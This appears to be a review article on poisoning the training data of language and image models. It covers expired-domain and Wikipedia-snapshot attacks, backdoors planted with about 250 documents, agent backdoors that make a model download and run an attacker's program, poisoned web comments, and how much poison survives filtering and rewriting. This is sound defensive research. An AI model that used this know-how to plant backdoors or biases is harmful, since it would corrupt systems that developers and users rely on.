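# Data poisoning through curated, synthetic and distilled training data, compared with raw web data

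## Where can poisoned data enter, and what does the attacker control there?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker plants or alters some of the training examples, someone else trains the model as usual, and the finished model behaves as the attacker wanted, either everywhere or only in certain situations. In its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on AI, the US standards institute NIST dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers used fake network traffic to mislead a program that writes detection signatures for computer worms. Today's large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, learn mostly from text that strangers have put on the web, so almost anyone can try to poison them.

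*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker supplies only data and the victim trains the model, from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training procedure and gives the victim a finished model.

Developers now discard most of a web crawl, score and reweight the remainder, use other models to rewrite parts of it, and add synthetic text. Research on poisoning mostly skipped these steps. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) complained that an "exceptionally vast literature" starts by assuming the attacker can change the training set and then studies the consequences. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) made much the same complaint about studies of fine-tuning in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe!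 Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*.

### A planted preference for a car brand

A marketing agency that wants chatbots to recommend Citroën over Renault could try to influence them by writing comments under articles about cars, without access to any AI company's computers. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) ran a laboratory version of this plan in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They wrote 60 short questions with answers that all favoured Citroën, for reasons such as comfort, cost and reliability. They added 40 of these to the training text of small language models and kept the other 20 for testing. They did the same to favour Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna.

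In the test, the model receives two completions that are identical except for the swapped brand names, and the attacker succeeds if the model assigns a higher probability to the favoured brand's version. Without poison, the attacker's success rate on the largest model (1.3 billion parameters) averaged 52.5% over the three rivalries, close to the 50% expected by chance. The rate was 71.5% when poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), and still 63.7% when it made up 0.001%.

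Then the researchers trained the models further on clean conversations, as any chatbot developer would. Most of the effect went away, leaving the heavily poisoned model at 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for the clean one.

The attack worked, but a later step outside the attacker's control undid most of its effect. The test also measured only a shift toward one of two sentences, in models far smaller than commercial ones. Still, no single example in the set looks like an attack, because a moderator would see only an opinionated answer about suspension and seats.

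### What attackers want

A slanted view of car makers is a mild case of a planted false belief. Attackers may also want to plant a backdoor, weaken safety training or make the model's output worse. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested examples of all of these on models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters, with poison making up 0.1% of the training data.

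A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. The trigger may be an odd string of characters or a less conspicuous feature, such as a sentence structure. Zhang and colleagues planted one backdoor that made the model repeat its own confidential instructions and another that made it answer in gibberish. After the usual chatbot training, some models with the gibberish backdoor produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger. Without the trigger, their output was indistinguishable from that of clean models by the same measure, so a tester who does not know the trigger has little evidence of the backdoor.

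Planted beliefs need no trigger, so they affect every user who asks about the subject. This makes them broader than a backdoor, but also easier for an outsider to discover by chance. Zhang and colleagues planted product preferences and factual errors, such as the claim that California is larger than Texas.

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and poisoned data can weaken it with or without a trigger. Of the four attacks Zhang and colleagues tried, only the attempt to plant such a weakness during pretraining did not persist. Refusals are easier to attack during fine-tuning. Li and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that a small set of harmful examples is enough to weaken them, and that some harmless-looking examples do so too.

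Poisoning can lower the quality of a model's output in general or make the model produce gibberish only when a trigger appears. NIST calls the general kind an availability attack and notes that it is usually noticeable because standard performance measures drop. The gibberish backdoor is subtler, and it could have non-criminal uses. For example, a publisher might put the trigger on its own pages to stop language models from using its articles.

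These goals overlap, since a backdoor is a method of delivery that can serve any of the others. Results are also hard to compare across goals, because the attack success rate (the share of test inputs on which the model shows the behaviour the attacker intended) means something different for each. A model that produces gibberish for 50% of triggered prompts is broken, but a score of 50% in the car-brand test means the attack had no effect.

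### From web page to trained model

Web data passes through about nine steps on its way to a trained model, though developers merge and reorder them. The first is the crawl. Most open training sets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of regular web snapshots. It stores each page as the server sends it, before any scripts run. Graf and colleagues found that the text of automatically placed advertisements never reaches the archive, because the browser loads it later, so attackers cannot use those advertisements to insert text. They also found that readers' comments are generally part of the page itself, so the archive does store them.

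Next, tools such as Resiliparse and Trafilatura extract the text by stripping out menus, headers and other boilerplate, and sometimes comments too. Fairly crude filters then apply blocklists of web addresses, language detection, and limits on length, symbols and repetition. Deduplication removes copies, but the order of these steps varies. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which trained a model on 20.7 trillion tokens, removed near-copies after applying the rules and before a last round of filtering by other language models.

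Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, give the counts for one large English dataset, built from twelve years of Common Crawl:

| After this step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Raw documents | 184.9 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 41.4 billion |
| Blocklist of addresses | 39.1 billion |
| Rule-based filter | 34.2 billion |
| Filter using a scoring model | 23.2 billion |

Further deduplication and sampling cut this to a dataset of two trillion tokens. Earlier stages had already removed seven in eight documents, but this hinders an attacker less than the figure suggests, because most of the removed documents were exact copies and more than half of the distinct documents remained. This kind of deduplication compares whole documents, so the same comment under a thousand different articles counts as a thousand different documents.

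Quality-based selection is stricter than filtering out plainly bad text, because it keeps only the examples that a scoring model rates highest. The scorer may be a small classifier, a statistical measure of how predictable the text is, or a language model instructed to judge writing quality or educational value. Selection can also repeat examples. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open language model whose developers repeated the best-rated web text. In the paper's illustration, the bottom 40% of documents is removed and the top 5% appears seven times, so a poisoned page in the top group would appear seven times in the training data instead of once.

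Some data also needs labels: a caption for an image, a rating, a choice between two answers. People supply these, and increasingly models do.

Models also write training text, and this synthetic data is no longer a minor source. Olmo 3's middle training stage uses 100 billion tokens, about 58 billion of them from datasets that its developers mark as synthetic. One of these datasets, CraneMath, began as a carefully filtered collection of mathematical web pages, which another company's model, Qwen3, then rewrote. A sentence from one of those pages passes through a crawler, an extractor, several filters and a language model before Olmo 3 trains on what remains of it.

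Compression is the least common step. A developer may replace a large dataset with a coreset, which is a small subset of its real examples, or with a few artificial examples that train a model almost as well as the full dataset would.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then turns it into an assistant, using far smaller sets of example answers and human preferences. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, from the software-security organisation OWASP, lists both stages as targets for poisoning, along with the data used for embeddings, the numerical vectors that systems convert text into.

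### One notation for all of it

Let $D$ be the data that the developer would have had without an attack, and $P$ the attacker's examples. The attacker adds $P$ to $D$. The model, however, trains on

$$T(D \cup P),$$

where $T$ stands for everything the developer does to the data before training. Raw, curated, synthetic and compressed data differ, for an attacker's purposes, in what $T$ is.

For an unfiltered crawl, $T$ is nearly the identity, so the attacker's text goes into training as written. Zhang and colleagues made this assumption. Their attacker could insert any documents up to a fixed budget, but could not control the order in which the model was trained on them and did not know the model's architecture or later fine-tuning.

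For curated data, $T$ is a selection rule. In its simplest form it keeps every example $x$ whose quality score $q(x)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$T(X) = \{x \in X : q(x) \ge \tau\}.$$

The attacker now has two jobs, to write text that changes the model and to write text that scores well, and one may get in the way of the other. The share of poisoned examples that remain is the retention rate. What becomes of the poison's share of the dataset depends on the clean data too. If poison makes up a share $\rho$ before selection, and selection keeps a fraction $r_P$ of the poison and $r_D$ of the clean data, the share afterwards is

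$$\rho' = \frac{\rho\, r_P}{\rho\, r_P + (1-\rho)\, r_D}.$$

Suppose 0.1% of a dataset is poisoned and a strict selector keeps a tenth of the clean data. If only 2% of the poison survives, its share falls to 0.02%. If half survives, its share rises to about 0.5%, even though the selector removed the other half. Li and colleagues observed such an increase in the proportion of harmful examples under one selection method, because it discarded harmless data faster.

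For synthetic data, $T$ is a model answering prompts. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, set it out this way. One developer trains a model $M$ on the poisoned data. A second developer, or the same one, draws up a set of queries $\mathcal{Q}$, collects the model's answers, and trains a new model on the pairs:

$$T(D \cup P) = \{(Q, R) : Q \in \mathcal{Q},\ R \sim M_{D \cup P}(\cdot \mid Q)\}.$$

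Synthetic data can be poisoned without containing any of the attacker's own sentences. The poison has to survive as a tendency of $M$, the model that generates the data, and it appears only in response to the right questions, which the attacker does not choose. Liang and colleagues found that ordinary attacks placed the planted content in under 0.1% of the synthetic examples.

In rewriting, the generator may be clean, and the poison is in the document it rephrases. The attacker therefore has to guess what a paraphrase will preserve. A claim about cars is much more likely to survive than a string of random characters. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed such strings, while about two-thirds of planted claims came through.

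For compressed data, $T$ is an optimisation. It looks for a small artificial dataset $S$ of $m$ examples such that a model trained on $S$, with parameters $\theta_S$, makes as few errors as possible on the original data:

$$T(D \cup P) = \arg\min_{|S| = m} L(\theta_S;\, D \cup P).$$

No individual example, clean or poisoned, survives this. Any trace of the poison remains because reproducing the poisoned part of the data helped lower the error $L$.

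Real pipelines chain such steps together, so that $T = T_k \circ \dots \circ T_1$, and an entry point is a position in the chain. A web commenter adds $P$ at the start, so it has to get past every step. A contractor who writes fine-tuning examples adds $P$ near the end, where perhaps one quality check is left. The commenter also can't fully predict $T$, since nobody outside knows which pages the crawler will visit. Graf and colleagues therefore estimate an inclusion probability, the chance that text planted on a web page ends up in the final training set, by multiplying the chances that the page accepts outside text, that the crawler and extractor keep it, and that the filters let it through. Their estimate for public comments was 0.13%.

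Developers of open training sets publish their filters, so an attacker can test a draft of the poisoned data against them. An attacker targeting a closed commercial model has to guess what the filters will remove.

### Two things called distillation

Researchers use the word "distillation" for two procedures that have little to do with each other.

Knowledge distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The outputs may be text, labels or the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible answer. When they are text, knowledge distillation is the same thing as training on synthetic data. For example, several of the Olmo 3 datasets consist of step-by-step reasoning by models such as Gemini and QwQ. The student can also be a model that filters training data. To build CuraWeb, the developers had GPT-4o label 500,000 documents and trained a 300-million-parameter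 model to imitate those labels. This model then scored the whole collection, and its scores helped to decide which documents stayed. A flaw in GPT-4o could therefore affect a language model trained on CuraWeb solely through which documents were left out.

Dataset distillation, also known as dataset condensation, is the optimisation described above. It compresses data and leaves the choice of model open. Researchers have tried it mostly on image classifiers, where a few artificial pictures for each category can stand in for thousands of photographs. (A coreset has the same purpose, but it contains only real examples, so in the notation it is a kind of selection.)

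An attacker who targets knowledge distillation needs the poison to appear in the teacher's outputs on prompts that someone else chose. Dataset distillation reduces the training data to a very small set, so the poison has to remain after that reduction.

### Number and share

The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned, while the attacker's effort depends on the number of poisoned examples. Zhang and colleagues limit their attacker to a share of the data, 0.1%. That would be a billion tokens in a dataset of a trillion, and more than 20 billion in the 20.7 trillion tokens of *JoyAI-LLM Flash*, which would be hard to plant. If attacks needed a fixed share, large models would be safer just because they train on more data.

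Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the backdoors they studied took roughly the same number of poisoned documents, about 250, whether the training dataset had 6 billion tokens or 260 billion. The largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the poisoned share of it was about 43 times smaller. Reporting only the number of poisoned documents, or only their share of the data, can make the same attack look trivial or hopeless.

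Curation can change the number of poisoned documents and their share of the dataset independently. A filter that keeps a random half of the documents halves the number of poisoned ones but leaves their share unchanged. Repeating the best-rated pages makes the model train more often on any poisoned pages among them, without adding new examples.

The attacker's share of the data also depends on whether it is counted in documents or tokens. Graf and colleagues simulated comments averaging 37.5 words on otherwise clean pages. Their 0.13% of documents is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, the Olmo 3 training data, but the share of tokens would be far smaller because most of the text on each affected page is not the attacker's.

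### The entry points compared

| Entry point | Who could attack | Access needed | What the attacker must predict | Size | Could a person inspect it? | Reuse by later models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw web crawl | Anyone who can publish or comment | None to the pipeline | Which pages the crawler visits, what extraction keeps | Billions of documents | No | Very wide |
| Published lists and snapshots of web content | Buyers of lapsed web domains, wiki editors | Control of a listed address, or a page open to editing | Little: the list is public, and snapshot times may be too | Up to billions of image-text pairs | Samples only | Wide |
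| Curated text corpus | Web authors whose text scores well, or the curator | As for the crawl, or write access to the files | The scoring model, its threshold, any repetition | Trillions of tokens | Samples only | Wide if the corpus is public |
| Fine-tuning and preference data | Contractors, volunteers, publishers of example sets | A place in the labelling project, or a popular upload | One or a few quality checks | 160,800 to 3.2 million examples in sets Liang and colleagues examined | Largely | Often one model family, more if public |
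| Synthetic data | Whoever poisoned the generator, or the text it rewrites | Earlier access to the generator's data or source text | Other people's prompts, or what a paraphrase keeps | Up to hundreds of billions of tokens | Samples, and the text reads smoothly | Wide if the data is public |
| Dataset distillation | Suppliers of the original data, or whoever compresses it | A share of the original data, or control of the optimisation | How the optimisation treats the poison | Sometimes a few examples per category | Yes, but the examples may not look like anything | Every model trained on the small set |

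The table shows that as the attacker moves from the open web towards fine-tuning data, access gets harder to obtain but fewer steps remain. Zhang and colleagues note that direct access to fine-tuning data allows stronger attacks, but companies often check such data by hand, while pretraining data is too large for anyone to verify. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) observes that scale rules out a full manual audit but can also dilute a trigger. Evidence from Souly and colleagues suggests that this dilution is not a reliable protection.

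Even within one row, attackers control different things. In Carlini and colleagues' study, an attacker could have taken over 0.01% of a large image dataset by buying lapsed domains for $60. The buyer chooses the images that later downloaders receive but can't change the captions, which the dataset's maintainer has already recorded. A Wikipedia editor controls a whole passage, but only for the few minutes before another editor reverts it. Some earlier work assumed that an attacker could choose both image and caption and leave them in place permanently.

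Data labelled "curated" may also be less trustworthy than the label suggests. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and American and allied partners, applies the term to lists of web addresses whose contents may have changed since anyone checked them. It rates plain web crawls as even riskier because they have no trusted curator to notice a malicious edit. The curator may also be the attacker when a dataset comes from an anonymous, unvetted supplier. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) warns of such curated datasets for vision models.

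A curated corpus can do more damage than the crawl behind it when other developers reuse it. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small language model trained on about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% of them derived from the web. Its developers took two popular public corpora, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, and relied on the original curators' filtering. They added a stricter cut-off on FineWeb-Edu's own educational score, which kept about a quarter of that corpus, and dropped empty documents, but they ran no further deduplication. This is a sensible way to save work, but a poisoned page that got past DCLM-Baseline's filters would not be inspected again.

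## How is raw web data poisoned, and how little is enough?

An attacker has to get poisoned data into a dataset, and enough of it to change the model. Researchers have mostly studied these two problems separately. Carlini and colleagues studied the first, using two attacks that exploit the delay between when someone checks a web page and when a copy of it enters a training set.

### Buying expired domains

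Many image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with captions, because storing billions of pictures is expensive and redistributing them raises copyright and privacy problems. People who train on such a dataset must download the pictures from the original websites, often years later. By then, some owners have let their domain names expire. Anyone who buys an expired name can put any picture at the listed address, and everyone who downloads the dataset after that receives it. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the downloader see different content at the same address.

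In 2022, researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets that list images by URL. Expired domains hosted between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images, with the highest share in the oldest dataset. New datasets had expired domains too. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker with $1,000 could have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images, because compiling the list had taken almost a year and some domains had expired in that time. In LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million images, $60 a year was enough to buy the domains behind 0.01% of them, or roughly 40,000 images.

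An old list is dangerous only if people still download from it. To check whether they do, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset, returned an error message to every visitor and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

They then tested the effect on their own copy of LAION-400M, using a model that learns to match images with captions. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, to make the model misclassify one chosen picture. This worked 60% of the time. Replacing the same number of images made a widely used filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe in over 90% of attempts.

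Buying 1,000 images for the attack is cheap, but it costs more than the dollar or two these figures together imply. The $60 buys the cheapest images, whatever their captions. The captions are fixed, so the attack needs images whose captions already fit the target, and the researchers budgeted $1,000 for those.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already done this. They searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one in an older dataset, owned by a domain speculator who used it to show advertisements, and none among the few thousand LAION-400M domains they checked.

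### Editing a page before a snapshot

The other attack, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning poisoning, needs only brief control of a page. Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site and instead publishes regular copies of the whole encyclopedia, which many developers train on. If the copying program reaches an article in the few minutes before editors undo a malicious edit, the edit stays in that copy permanently.

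The program went through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace when the researchers studied it, so they could usually predict when it would reach an article to within about half an hour. They made no edits themselves, but found from the public edit history that about a third of reversions took more than an hour. They estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. For the other languages they examined, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. Multilingual training sets tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia than English ones do.

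Nobody is likely to reach 6.5% in practice because the estimate ignores limits on rapid editing and bans on abusive accounts, as the researchers acknowledge. But an attacker with a narrow aim may need far fewer articles.

### What has changed since

The dataset maintainers have partly closed the first gap by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the image file, with each image's address. The downloader discards any file that doesn't match its hash. By 2024 six datasets had added hashes: Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and three parts of LAION-5B. Carlini and colleagues also added a check to the downloading tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. Three datasets released after their warning, including OBELISC and Falcon RefinedWeb, came without hashes.

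Checking images against their original hashes discards a lot of usable data. Of the 2.9 million Conceptual Captions images still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, mostly because websites resize and recompress pictures for harmless reasons. The researchers told Wikipedia about the problem and suggested copying articles in random order or holding back recent edits for review, but they reported no change to its procedure. Hashes don't help with an ordinary web crawl, because there is no earlier, trusted copy to compare a page with.

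### Does the poison outlast chatbot training?

A planted behaviour is of little use if the developer's later training removes it. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it survives by training models of five sizes on 100 billion tokens each, about 5% of the full dataset behind the open OLMo models. The poisoned documents looked like chat transcripts, in formats different from the one the finished chatbots used. They then trained the models on examples of helpful and safe answers, and on pairs of better and worse answers.

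An attack counted as persistent if it still had any measurable effect after all this. The three attacks that met this low standard at a poisoning rate of 0.1% varied widely in strength. The backdoor that made models produce gibberish worked almost perfectly, but the one that made them leak confidential instructions outperformed a hand-written attack on clean models only when the poisoned model had more than a billion parameters. The planted preferences and errors produced a consistent bias.

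The one attack that failed targeted safety training, and its trigger often made answers incoherent instead of unsafe. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to learn the intended pattern, so a stronger model might give a different result.

Only the gibberish backdoor was tested at rates below 0.1%, so how far below that the other attacks would work remained unknown. The backdoor worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it still clearly worked at 0.001%, which is a million tokens out of 100 billion. The lowest rate tested was 0.0001%.

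Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically poison 0.1% of the training data, because Wikipedia supplies 4.3% of the OLMo data and altering 6.5% of Wikipedia would give an attacker control of about 0.27% of the total. But that would take successful edits to one article in fifteen, which is implausible given the limits on editing. Poisoning 0.001% of the data would take less than a hundredth of that effort, so the result at that rate is more worrying, even though it covers only a crude form of sabotage.

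### Two hundred and fifty documents

Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents are enough by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a computing budget, so the larger models also got more clean text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount to separate the effect of model size from that of data size. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the data and trained each configuration three times, for 72 models in all.

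The attack again aimed to make models produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as noticeable damage. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

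This fits the earlier result fairly well when the poison is counted in tokens. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect at a million tokens but not at 100,000, and Souly and colleagues saw one at 420,000 but not at about 168,000. The agreement is only rough because the two teams wrote their poison differently and measured its effect at different stages of training.

Models easily learn to produce gibberish, so Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original run, and varied the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. Planting the behaviour took more poisoned examples when many of them were packed into the same batch, the group of examples that a model learns from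 in one step. The researchers think the model may need a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data. In a real attack, the poisoned documents would be scattered through the training data and would rarely share a batch.

Souly and colleagues got similar results when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, GPT-3.5-Turbo. Here the backdoor made the models answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes.

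Some of the developer's choices mattered much more than the amount of clean data. Lowering the learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the model, raised the number of examples needed to poison GPT-3.5-Turbo from 20 to 90. The order of the data also mattered. If all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, enough clean examples afterwards removed nearly all of its effect.

Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they did not put their pretrained models through realistic chatbot and safety training. Their small simulation suggests that such training might weaken a backdoor. They taught poisoned models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for teaching a model to refuse harmful requests. About 100 examples brought the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-Turbo below 30%, and similar training almost eliminated the backdoor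 in Pythia. But this training targeted the planted behaviour directly, which developers can do only for behaviour they expect, such as harmful answers.

### A harder behaviour needs more

Souly and colleagues also left open whether more complex behaviours, such as harmful actions by AI agents, need more poison. A year later Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), who include members of both earlier groups, tested the agent case in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch and turned each into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's server.

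The experiments compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker has to put somewhere the agent will read it. The other was a file path containing a certain company's name, which may already be on the victim's computer. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the file path made the largest model issue the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests, and a single attempt succeeded about half the time. With the rare string, the figures were 10.5% and 1.8%. These results came after three further stages of clean training, so a backdoor planted in pretraining can survive later training. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks and almost never issued the command without the trigger.

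The wording of the poison made a large difference. Transcripts of an agent obeying the trigger, modelled on the method of Zhang and colleagues, reached only 3.2% with the file path, while ordinary prose that stated the rule as a fact reached 92.7%. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily overwrites a learned response but leaves a false belief intact, though they did not test this directly.

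Their poisoning rate of 0.1% amounts to about half a million documents. With 2,500 documents the backdoor fired on at most 1.4% of requests, and with 250 it never fired at any of the three sizes. These low-dose results come from single runs and are noisy; in one series, 50,000 documents did slightly worse than 2,500. But the gap is far too large for noise to explain, and 250 documents should not be assumed to be enough for every backdoor an attacker might want. General damage to a model follows a different pattern. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that perplexity on clean text rises roughly as a power of the poisoning rate.

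It is also unclear whether larger models are easier to poison. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, success with the file path rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for planted brand preferences. After fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The two studies differed in the behaviours they tested, the training and the range of model sizes, so we can't safely assume that either trend holds for commercial models.

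### The image case

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) showed that image generators can be poisoned with similarly few examples. It presents a tool for artists and publishers who want to deter developers from training on their work without permission. The tool can alter a picture of a dog so slightly that people still see a dog, while the features a model extracts resemble those of a cat. About 100 such pictures were enough to make several generators, including Stable Diffusion XL, produce the wrong thing for a chosen word. Simply pairing pictures with wrong captions took 500 to 1,000.

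A few altered pictures are enough because even a huge dataset contains relatively few pictures of any one thing. Shan and colleagues found that, in a collection of 600 million images, more than 92% of concepts were each mentioned in fewer than 0.04% of the captions. The number of altered pictures needed grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures of the same and related concepts, and averaged about 2% of that number.

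### Poison that has already arrived

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers put the poison into the training set themselves. Carlini and colleagues swapped the images in their own copy of the dataset, Shan and colleagues added altered pictures, and the three teams that planted backdoors in language models mixed their examples into the training data. Their results therefore show what poison does once it is in the training set, but don't measure how likely it is to get there.

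An attacker who wants to get 250 documents into training would have to publish more than 250, possibly far more. Shan and colleagues designed their poisoned images to work in small numbers partly because they expected developers to miss many of them when collecting data. For text, the known attack that needs the fewest poisoned documents may also be one of the easiest to filter out. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a perplexity filter might catch documents full of gibberish, but they expect planted opinions in plain English to get past most filters.

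## How much poison survives crawling, cleaning and filtering?

How many extra documents an attacker has to publish to get 250 into a training set depends largely on what the filters look for.

### What the filters look for

Ettinger and colleagues published their whole procedure for Olmo 3. They began with 252.6 billion web documents. Blocklists, language detection and simple rules about form cut these to 38.8 billion, and deduplication left 9.7 billion.

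A quality classifier, a small, fast program that learns to tell two sets of examples apart, scored the remaining documents. The "good" set contained chatbot conversations and answers from a forum where people explain things in simple terms, and the other contained web text that had passed only basic filtering. A high score therefore means a document resembles a helpful explanation or a chatbot's answer. The developers ranked documents within each of 24 topics, so a page about cars was compared only with other pages on the same topic.

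None of these steps involves checking whether a claim is true.

Pipelines differ greatly in how much they discard. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied several standard filters to the same sample of Common Crawl. An English filter alone kept 28.2% of the tokens, the rules used to build the RefinedWeb dataset kept 13%, and the full DCLM-Baseline pipeline kept 2.1%.

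Some newer pipelines have looser rules because the old ones threw away useful mathematics and code. When Li and colleagues built CuraWeb, their rules kept 87.3% of documents, while the traditional versions would have kept 32.6%. Pages on mathematics, science and programming skipped the rules and went straight to a scoring model, which rated writing, coherence, completeness and safety. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that treats each subject separately and applies no quality classifier to mathematics. Unusually, the scoring model in the *JoyAI-LLM Flash* pipeline also rates factual accuracy.

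### Comments on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues followed poisoned comments through the Olmo 3 filters to measure the three factors behind their inclusion probability. They first scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl snapshot and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. They then replaced existing comments in the saved pages with poisoned questions and answers, so no real website was affected. The extraction tool kept the planted text in 71.9% of cases. Of the pages that still contained it, 28.8% passed the rules, 40.4% of those passed the English checks, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality classifier. That leaves 5.5%, and the product of the three factors is

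$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013, \text{ or } 0.13\%.$$

Most of the loss at the filtering stage had little to do with the poison. Pages with their original comments passed the same filters 7.2% of the time, so the poisoned pages survived about three-quarters as often as ordinary ones. The filters score whole pages, and a comment of about 38 words is usually a small part of one. One page with a test comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia scored almost 300 times the quality threshold for its topic. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise its comments over several rounds based on feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival.

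At 0.13%, getting 250 documents into the dataset would take roughly 190,000 pages. An attacker can skip the pages without a comment system, which leaves only about 6,300 to post on. Fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let visitors post without an account. An attacker limited to those would have to look through about 800,000 pages to find enough, but would still post only about 6,300 comments, assuming that these pages pass the filters as often as the others.

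The estimate is probably too favourable to the attacker, because each simulated comment replaced one that a website had already published, so the test left out spam blockers and moderators. Looser filters would raise the figure. If the rules kept 87.3% of pages, as CuraWeb's did, instead of 28.8%, and nothing else changed, the inclusion probability would triple to about 0.4%. This is a rough guide, because CuraWeb's figure is for English pages and the 28.8% is for pages in all languages.

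Advertisements do not reach the Common Crawl archive, and Graf and colleagues found that crawlers that load pages in a full browser do not capture them as text either. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages this way, about three-quarters of the advertising slots held separate frames whose contents were not part of the page's text. In the few slots with readable text, that text came from the advertising platform rather than an advertiser.

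### How many comments would change a model?

The figure of 190,000 pages combines two studies that used very different poison. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents averaged about 1,700 tokens each, while a 38-word comment has about 50. Matching the total amount of poisoned text would take around 8,400 comments in the final dataset, which would require attempts on about six million pages. Graf and colleagues did not test a backdoor delivered through comments, so it is unclear whether 250 short comments could plant one.

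In their brand-preference experiment, a poisoning rate of 0.1% shifted the largest model's preference by 19.0 percentage points before any fine-tuning and 2.6 points after it. That model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so the attacker would need roughly a million poisoned comments in the training data. At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, the attacker would have to try nearly 800 million pages to get that many included.

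A campaign with a hundredth of the poison would have shifted the finished chatbot almost as much. At a rate of 0.001%, or about 10,000 comments, the shift was 11.2 points in the base model and 2.3 after tuning. The shifts after tuning were small at both rates, and the test used only 20 pairs of completions for each rivalry, so the difference between them may be noise.

The wording of the comments also makes the attack harder. The poison in the results above had speaker labels, like a chat transcript, so a developer could easily filter it out. Poison without the labels looked more like ordinary comments and shifted the base model almost as much, by 18.2 points, but no effect remained in the largest model after tuning.

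### What a paraphrase keeps

To test whether poison survives rewriting, Graf and colleagues took poisoned pages that had passed every filter and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase them in the style of Wikipedia. Brand claims survived in 65.3% of documents and random characters in 1.2%. Questions repeated word for word, which teach a model to reveal its instructions, survived in 1.0%.

For poison meant to make a model answer harmful requests, the harmful content survived rewriting in 70.0% of documents, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%. Most of the rewritten documents could therefore no longer teach the model to associate the trigger with harmful content.

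### Poison that website owners already serve

Graf and colleagues simulated their attack, but some website owners already feed bad data to AI crawlers on purpose. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies three of the tools these owners use. Poison Fountain is a service that generates code and technical text with deliberate mistakes, which website owners can send to crawlers in place of their own pages. Nepenthes and Iocaine are "tarpits", which trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages to waste its time.

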